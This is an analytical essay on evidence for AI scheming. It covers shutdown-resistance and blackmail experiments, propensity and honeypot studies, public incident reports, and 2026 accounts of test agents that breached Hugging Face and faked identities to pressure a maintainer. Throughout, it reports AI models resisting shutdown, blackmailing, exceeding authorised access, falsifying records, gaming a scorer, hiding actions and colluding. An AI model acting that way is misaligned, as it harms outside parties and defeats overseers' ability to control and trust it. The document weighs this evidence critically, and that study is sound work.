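Laboratory researchers can run tests that were impossible on Moltbook, but their results are also disputed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so they weren't outsiders to the field.

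Ape language research began with impressive anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session and counted the signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange, with little or no grammar. Terrace had also considered a simpler explanation, that a chimp will eventually get something it likes if it keeps signing the names of such things.

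Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the scheming literature, beginning with its reliance on anecdotes. In one of the best-known, GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

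Another complaint is that many studies lack control conditions. They compare a model with perfect behaviour and treat any shortfall as a warning, although a model that makes random errors would fall short too. One study of models that cheated at chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as "hacking", on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

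One proposed control applies to tests in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down. A researcher could tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers in the same way over the desserts, its wavering about shutdown may reflect contradictory instructions more than any attachment to existence.

Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor is the most relevant to role-play. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly tells us little about his own wishes, or about what he will do after the performance. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that a model is "pretending", because a pretender needs an identity of its own to return to. The comparison works for motives but less well for predicting behaviour, because an agent can play its role in the real world, as MJ Rathbun did when it wrote about a real person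 on a real blog.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. One objection they answer is that a capacity to scheme is dangerous whether or not the model is inclined to use it. They reply that a fully compliant model is a smaller risk because "you can tell them what to do". That is true for a careful operator, but it is less reassuring if the operator resembles the person who set up ChaosGPT. They concede more to the objection that AI models, unlike apes, improve every few months, so researchers who wait for every possible control could give a warning too late.

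### Do models resist being shut down?

The dispute over shutdown shows what happens when someone changes the instructions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models work through maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would cause it to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when its prompt included an instruction to comply. To many readers, the model appeared to be trying to stay alive.

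*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the original wording, the model went straight on to the next problem, which led to its shutdown, in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The team counted a model that tried to hand in its answers early as disobedient, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Compliance rose to 84% when the prompt warned of the shutdown notice and asked the model to comply, and to 100% when the prompt also made clear that the shutdown order took priority over the maths.

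The team then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. This was the test most likely to reveal a drive to survive, but Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied under the same instructions in 500 runs each. In another version, the shutdown order came after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models obeyed it every time. Resistance had appeared only when shutdown would have interrupted the task.

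Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was partly playing a game. In a third of the runs in which it disobeyed the original prompt, its reasoning included the question of whether the notice was part of the real challenge. It disobeyed in fewer runs after the advance warning, and 89% of those included the same question. The team compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume the announcement is another puzzle.

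The DeepMind team doesn't claim its wording would work everywhere. A result of zero in 1,000 runs means the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for that prompt in that setting. Palisade had also tried clearer prompts and still saw some resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its own setup, it worked less well than the team's own wording.

A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups agree more than readers thought. He said Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and he too thinks it comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others, he said, had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He added that there are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can probably find one that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps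 one that produces it, so readers need to know how long the search took. He said Palisade had found resistance on about its second attempt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critical assessment of arguments that advanced AI will be hard to switch off, also finds large differences between models. In Palisade's data, a request to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. The paper accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but adds that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

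Given the Grok figure, ambiguous instructions probably don't explain every model's behaviour. But even Grok may have been trying to finish its maths. The clearest test would be to give it the shutdown order after its last answer, as DeepMind did with the other models.

If the models were protecting a task, it was one the user had given them, so whether they had a goal of their own depends on what "their own" means. In the discussion below the DeepMind write-up, one participant distinguishes a model that adopts whatever goal it receives in a prompt, which is a powerful tool, from a model that keeps the same goal across contexts. Someone could control the first kind by writing in the prompt that shutdown always takes priority.

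Another participant thinks the distinction matters much less, because almost any task is easier for an agent that is still running. An agent could therefore conclude anew in each session that it should avoid shutdown, which would be about as dangerous as a permanent wish to survive. The first participant's distinction still seems right for the narrower question of role-play and goals. A borrowed goal ends with the task, and in DeepMind's control runs the resistance ended with it. While the task lasts, though, the operator has much the same problem in both cases.

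### Blackmail, and whether the model thought it was real

Clearer instructions had less effect in a more dramatic setting. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model played an assistant called Alex, which learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

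The researchers varied two possible motives for blackmail: a threat to replace the model, and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new direction. When both were present, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. When only the threat was present, it still did so in 86, although the emails said its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. When neither was present, no model blackmailed anyone.

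These controls are better than those in most of the studies Summerfield and colleagues criticise, and they show that the threat or the conflict caused the blackmail. They don't show whether the model wanted to survive or was continuing a dramatic story, which is the explanation Anthropic later favoured. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had removed honest alternatives by making the other directors unreachable. They say the models preferred ethical options when those were available.

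A further experiment tested whether explicit rules would stop the behaviour. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Ambiguous instructions are unlikely to explain the remaining cases, since the rule was plain. But the scene still included the affair and the deadline, so the model could have been role-playing.

To see whether Claude Opus 4 was just performing for a test, the researchers added a note to the replacement scenario's prompt asking the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

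| What Claude Opus 4 said about the scenario | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| It is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | Not reported |

This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed people only because it had detected that nothing was at stake. Anthropic suggests that its experiments may therefore underestimate how much models would misbehave in real life.

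That inference is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. A model deeply in character as Alex would probably write that the threat is real, since Alex would think so, and would also blackmail the executive. The role-play could then cause both the statement and the blackmail, without either reflecting what the model believed. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

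The note, which invited the model to think about its situation, also seems to have prevented most of the blackmail by itself. Even if the model blackmailed the executive in every run without a verdict, the overall blackmail rate would be about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without the note. This drop is easier to explain if the model had been following a story than if it had a firm goal, although a model with a firm goal might also behave well once it suspected a test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control what the model believes about its situation, which is why Anthropic's later work on suppressing the concept "fake" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 is useful.

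### Measuring inclination instead of ability

Several studies from 2026 try to meet the demand for controls. They focus on propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to do something, rather than whether it can.

*Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, varies twelve features of the environment and measures how much each one changes the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. It doesn't try to give a single rate of misbehaviour, since any such rate depends on how the scenario is written. It classes six of the features as strategic and six as non-strategic. When the behaviour is rare, an odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles its rate, for instance from 2% to 4%.

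Models of every ability level responded to instructions to pursue their goals, act independently or avoid misaligned actions. This supports the view that much alarming behaviour comes from the prompt. More capable models also responded more strongly to a conflict between goals. This is more worrying because an agent that really pursued goals would be sensitive to such conflicts. It isn't conclusive, since a more capable model would also be better at noticing what a scenario is about and playing along.

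*SchemeArena* (2026) separates three questions that scheming studies often mix up: whether an agent schemes without guidance, whether it can scheme when guided, and whether its written reasoning matches its actions. The third question matters here because a role-playing agent might well reason like a schemer and then do nothing. The tests are limited because they use older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and because another language model invents the results of the agent's tool calls, which could make the environment seem fictional.

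*AutoHoney* places honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, in real software projects. For example, an agent tidying up code might have a chance to weaken an oversight mechanism. Unlike the blackmail scenario, these tasks involve no affair or deadline, so the model has much less of a story to continue. Repeatedly taking such opportunities without a persona prompt would be better evidence that an agent has a goal of its own than blackmailing a fictional executive.

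Models have also concealed their actions in laboratory tests. Lynch and colleagues tested twelve models, 20 times each, in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs and hid what it had done in 11. The other eleven models hid an intervention only once in 220 runs, though most of them interfered fairly often and told their colleagues. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini admitted the interference only when a colleague asked direct questions about it.

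Nobody had told Gemini to hide anything, so honest misunderstanding is a poor explanation. But the scenario also gave Gemini a role to play. The company's records showed that it had worked there for two months, had raised its objection twice and had lost its permission to post about it. These records cast Gemini as the overruled employee, a familiar character who resorts to sabotage. Running the same task without the history of objections would show how much this role contributed to Gemini's behavior.

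In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Gemini hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so mentioning a test made little visible difference, though there were too few runs to conclude much. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such results, because they looked for scenarios that produce failures and adjusted them to particular models.

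### A goal that researchers can see inside a model

It helps to know what the tests show when an agent certainly has a goal because somebody gave it one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes such a case, in which researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a grid of walls and open squares to a marked goal.

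The agent did well on several of the tests above. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%), though a gap that small could be chance.

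Somebody who watched only those runs might conclude that the agent wanted keys and would even accept a small loss to get them. More likely, the model treats a key as something to collect because keys nearly always matter in the games and puzzles people write about. This is a small example of the imitation problem, in which a habit from the training text can carry over to a new setting and look like a preference.

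The researchers also trained probes, which are small networks trained to predict a particular fact from another network's internal activity. From the model's activity, the probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the agent was planning. The agent's actions mostly fitted this map. Such a map could help to distinguish an agent that has given up on a goal from one that is confused about where the goal is.

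Finding a hostile goal in a Moltbook agent would be much harder, because the grid researchers knew which square to look for, but nobody knows in advance what an agent's secret aim might be or how the model would represent it. A probe also shows only that information is present. To show that the information drives the behaviour, researchers would have to alter it and see the behaviour change. According to the study, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

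### Reports of scheming from the public

Evidence from ordinary use avoids artificial laboratory scenarios. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for people's own screenshots and shared chats. Keyword searches found about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420 that might be relevant, and a better one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

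The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a broad category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment, such as an OpenClaw agent that kept clearing out a user's inbox after several orders to stop. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while potentially relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. They say that models may have become more inclined to scheme, but that people may also have been using more agents or posting better evidence. The last month began soon after OpenClaw and Moltbook became famous, so growing use must account for some of the rise.

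The researchers set out to control four sources of error: faked transcripts, exaggerated claims, ordinary mistakes and experiments. Role-play is not among them, but some of their precautions would catch part of it. The scoring instructions require filtering out jokes, memes and promotional material, marking down posts in which the behaviour may be an artefact of prompting, and choosing the lower score when in doubt. These measures should remove obvious cases, such as a user posting a chatbot's impression of a villain for laughs.

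Filters can't remove a prompted case when the prompt isn't visible, and a screenshot usually shows only the end of an exchange. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed well with those of two human experts, slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts were judging the same screenshots, so the agreement shows that Claude and people find the same things suspicious, not that either can tell what caused them.

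MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh scored 8 out of 9, higher than any other incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the cause appears to be strategic misalignment rather than malicious prompting, because the operator's file wasn't explicitly designed to cause such behaviour. They overlook the possibility that the agent was playing the part the file described, which explains the attack at least as well.

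Most of the other incidents are less dramatic. Nearly three quarters have the lowest qualifying score, and the most common deception was an agent claiming to have done work that it hadn't. One coding agent repeatedly said it had fixed a fault, then invented data to make the repair look real. A tendency to make tasks look finished, which training could easily reward, would explain this better than a hostile goal or an agent role-playing a rebel machine.

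Some coding assistants have reportedly put code into live systems after users had forbidden it. The researchers suggest that training may have given these models an implicit goal of writing and releasing code, which the models pursue even when told to stop. This is closer to the behavioural definition of a goal than anything in the manifestos, since the same outcome recurs with different users and against their wishes. The suggestion is still only a hypothesis. The reports come from separate people using several different products, and each person had asked for help with code to begin with.

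A researcher could test this by giving one of these assistants a job in which releasing code is possible but has nothing to do with the request. For the other reports, Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that some uses of the data might require contacting the person who posted the screenshot for more information. The persona file and the conversation leading up to the screenshot would be the most useful things to request.

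## How do the break-ins by test agents in 2026 compare with the role-play cases?

In July 2026, in the most serious incident of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators were able to see the instructions and conversation that led up to the behaviour, which a screenshot leaves out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices by two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

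### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions made clear that only the named flaw counted. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was publicly available.

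Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the named flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents seem to have cheated because some tasks appeared impossible.

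OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas on a shared internal service, where other agents could see the request. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Assuming that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board.

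Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI wasn't running such a scorer. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

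The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded private data and code.

### What the agents said to one another

When one agent found the message board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Another wrote "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", and a third wrote "We should obey collective" while deciding whether to risk its own run in an experiment.

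These lines would have fitted in on Moltbook, but most of the messages on the board were about work. Agents asked technical questions, shared results and warned each other about failed experiments. They developed rules for shared equipment that let an agent claim ownership of something, put a hold on it or veto another agent's plan. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

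Most messages were strings of abbreviations joined by underscores. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that lacked the context an outsider would need, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Entries on the board also had a length limit. This makes compression a better explanation here than it was for the surreal metaphors in Emergence World. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures identify the writer without hiding the message, so this was nearly the opposite of the private language that alarmed people on Moltbook.

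Unlike most agents on Moltbook, these agents answered one another. They addressed nearly 25,000 messages to particular agents, handed unfinished work to successors and reused each other's terms for days.

Some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to try experiments that could end their runs. One agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for the permanent loss of a character. An agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had seen a flag it shouldn't have and expected to fail whatever it did.

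The reasoning behind the sacrifice was mostly about the chances of passing, though the vocabulary may well come from games and science fiction. One agent had been the first to propose a kind of experiment that would report on the scorer after a run ended. It removed its own version minutes before submitting because it had decided that the experiment endangered its score for too little benefit.

### What they were looking for

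METR had a language model go through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model could assign more than one motive to each agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
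| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis chose one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how they would be scored, whereas OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on stealing solutions. These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because an agent looking for records of other runs might have wanted them either to understand the scoring or to steal solutions.

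The numbers are uncertain. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's analysis, had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. As in the blackmail tests, the written reasoning may also be misleading.

However, METR's reading also fits what the agents did. They already had the flags, so working further to disguise them made sense only if they expected a scorer to check. One agent, which had assigned much of the work on fooling the scorer, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of budget.

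The agents don't seem to have mistaken the attack for part of the exercise, whereas Gemini may have made that mistake about the shutdown notice. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

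In July, before these transcripts had been analysed, Fortune (2026) ran the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The later evidence fits the second half of that heading much better than the first. It is also compatible with the article's quote from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, even though it had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no cases in which an agent did so.

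### Did they alter records?

At least 96 of the transcripts contain falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but a different one ran. METR describes all the cases it found as small, obvious tests of the technique. Agents also tried to delete evidence that they had seen a flag improperly, but METR saw no successful attempt in the period it studied. It can't rule out more sophisticated tampering, which would be harder to detect.

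When the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also thought a good deal about getting past automated security checks. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were modest, such as a harmless-sounding description on a malicious code change at Hugging Face. This is still concealment that nobody had asked for, but it doesn't suggest the agents were hiding a larger plan.

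### The tests side by side

The table compares this incident with the alarming posts on Moltbook and the towns in Emergence World, using the main tests for a goal.

| Test | Hugging Face incident | Moltbook | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the instructions known? | Yes, a hacking task with one permitted method | The forum's skill file is known, but operators' instructions are mostly unknown | Yes for the May study, whose prompts are public |
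| Was there a persona? | None reported | Usually possible, but the files are mostly unknown | Yes, a detailed role for each agent |
| Was there real action? | Yes, against outside companies | Mostly posts | Almost entirely inside the simulation |
| Did agents overcome obstacles? | Yes, repeatedly and over several days | Little sign of it, and most projects lapsed | Sometimes, within the simulation |
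| Was there concealment? | Yes, mainly from an automated scorer | Calls for private communication, but hidden action is unknown | Lies to other agents; hiding from humans is reported but unproven |
| Did it persist outside the task? | Similar behaviour in other tasks; unknown without any task | Unknown | Unknown |

The test agents had no known persona prompt to remove, but OpenAI ran a related experiment after the incident. It measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the light system prompt used in research and then with the prompt and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI says the customer setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup.

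That is a large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they changed the prompt and the software at the same time. OpenAI had shut down the internal model by 25 July, so the experiments may have used a different one. The result resembles DeepMind's shutdown experiment, in which clearer instructions made the resistance disappear. It doesn't show that the July attack was role-play, because a rule against certain methods can stop an agent without changing its goal.

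The evidence on persistence comes from training. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time. The site's interface didn't allow this, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time. Training rewarded the agent in cases like this. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

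The tendency therefore appeared in several kinds of task, and training had strengthened it. That evidence comes closer to meeting the behavioural definition of a goal than anything known about a Moltbook agent. Whether the goal was misaligned depends on how we describe the outcome. OpenAI wanted the spreadsheet filled in, so that agent was pursuing the developer's aim by forbidden means. Many of the July agents had given up on solving their tasks and were trying to get a passing score anyway, which OpenAI did not intend.

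"Unauthorised pursuit of success at a task" covers both. It differs from playing a character, since no known persona or story explains the choice of target. It also differs from a wish for independence. An agent that wanted independence would presumably have used its new access to copy itself or to keep running. The published accounts don't describe this, and some agents risked ending their own runs to help the others cheat. But METR did not include self-preservation among the twelve behaviours it searched for across its transcripts, so it could have missed examples. It also could not investigate the period that included 19 July, when agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure.

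Pursuing a task can lead an agent to seek more access for the same reason it can lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in credentials or infrastructure that might be useful to everyone.

METR couldn't run the internal model, so it couldn't test how changing the prompt affected its behaviour. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that in July METR had called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

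### Was it a conspiracy?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a secret message board, a sprawling hierarchy, a "boss" that assigned jobs and agents that "sacrificed their own". Most of this has a basis in METR's report, and Axios mentions that the agents were trying to beat a test. But the "boss" sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and METR says it wasn't a primary coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. METR also warns that the model it used for its analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

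The word "conspiracy" fits fairly well if it just means cooperating on something that the participants know is forbidden. It is misleading if it suggests a plot against humanity, because the agents were mostly working against a scoring program that they had partly imagined.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's 4 August announcement, as reported by Cyber Daily, agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). One model took 17 of them, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* identifies it as Anthropic's Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

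Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

The fake identities make this case more worrying in one respect than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were trying to deceive a person. They also show that an agent can role-play in pursuit of a goal. An agent that invents a supporter for its code is playing a part, but it chose that part to help it solve the challenge. MJ Rathbun also publicly pressured an open-source maintainer, but its character came from its persona file.

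Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for the British case. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, hadn't explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there. AISI's paper describes the targets as "in practice" real, which leaves open whether the agents thought the targets were part of the exercise. If they did, inventing a few people may have seemed like a legitimate move in a game. AISI could test this by rerunning the challenge in a closed copy of the internet, with a clear rule about outside targets in half the runs.

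### The opposite mistake

AISI, the government body that ran the British tests, had to report that its own precautions had failed. Some commentators nonetheless suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, according to Out-Law. The suspicion was understandable after Moltbook, with its fake screenshots and marketing bots. People who had learned that alarming AI stories were staged could easily have dismissed these incidents too.

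The Hugging Face agents were breaking into a company's servers, but observers could have dismissed their behavior for the same reason. A screenshot containing "swarm", "collective" and "permadeath" would look like science fiction, and someone who knew how models imitate stories might not have investigated further.

OpenAI made a related mistake in response to a less dramatic warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nothing suggests they thought the agents were role-playing, but they underestimated what the agents' communication could lead to.

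The tone of the agents' messages would have been a poor guide to the danger. No known action followed the purge manifesto posted on Moltbook. The note asking for a missing file sounded harmless, but it was an early example of the improvised communication that agents later used to organise the attack on Hugging Face.
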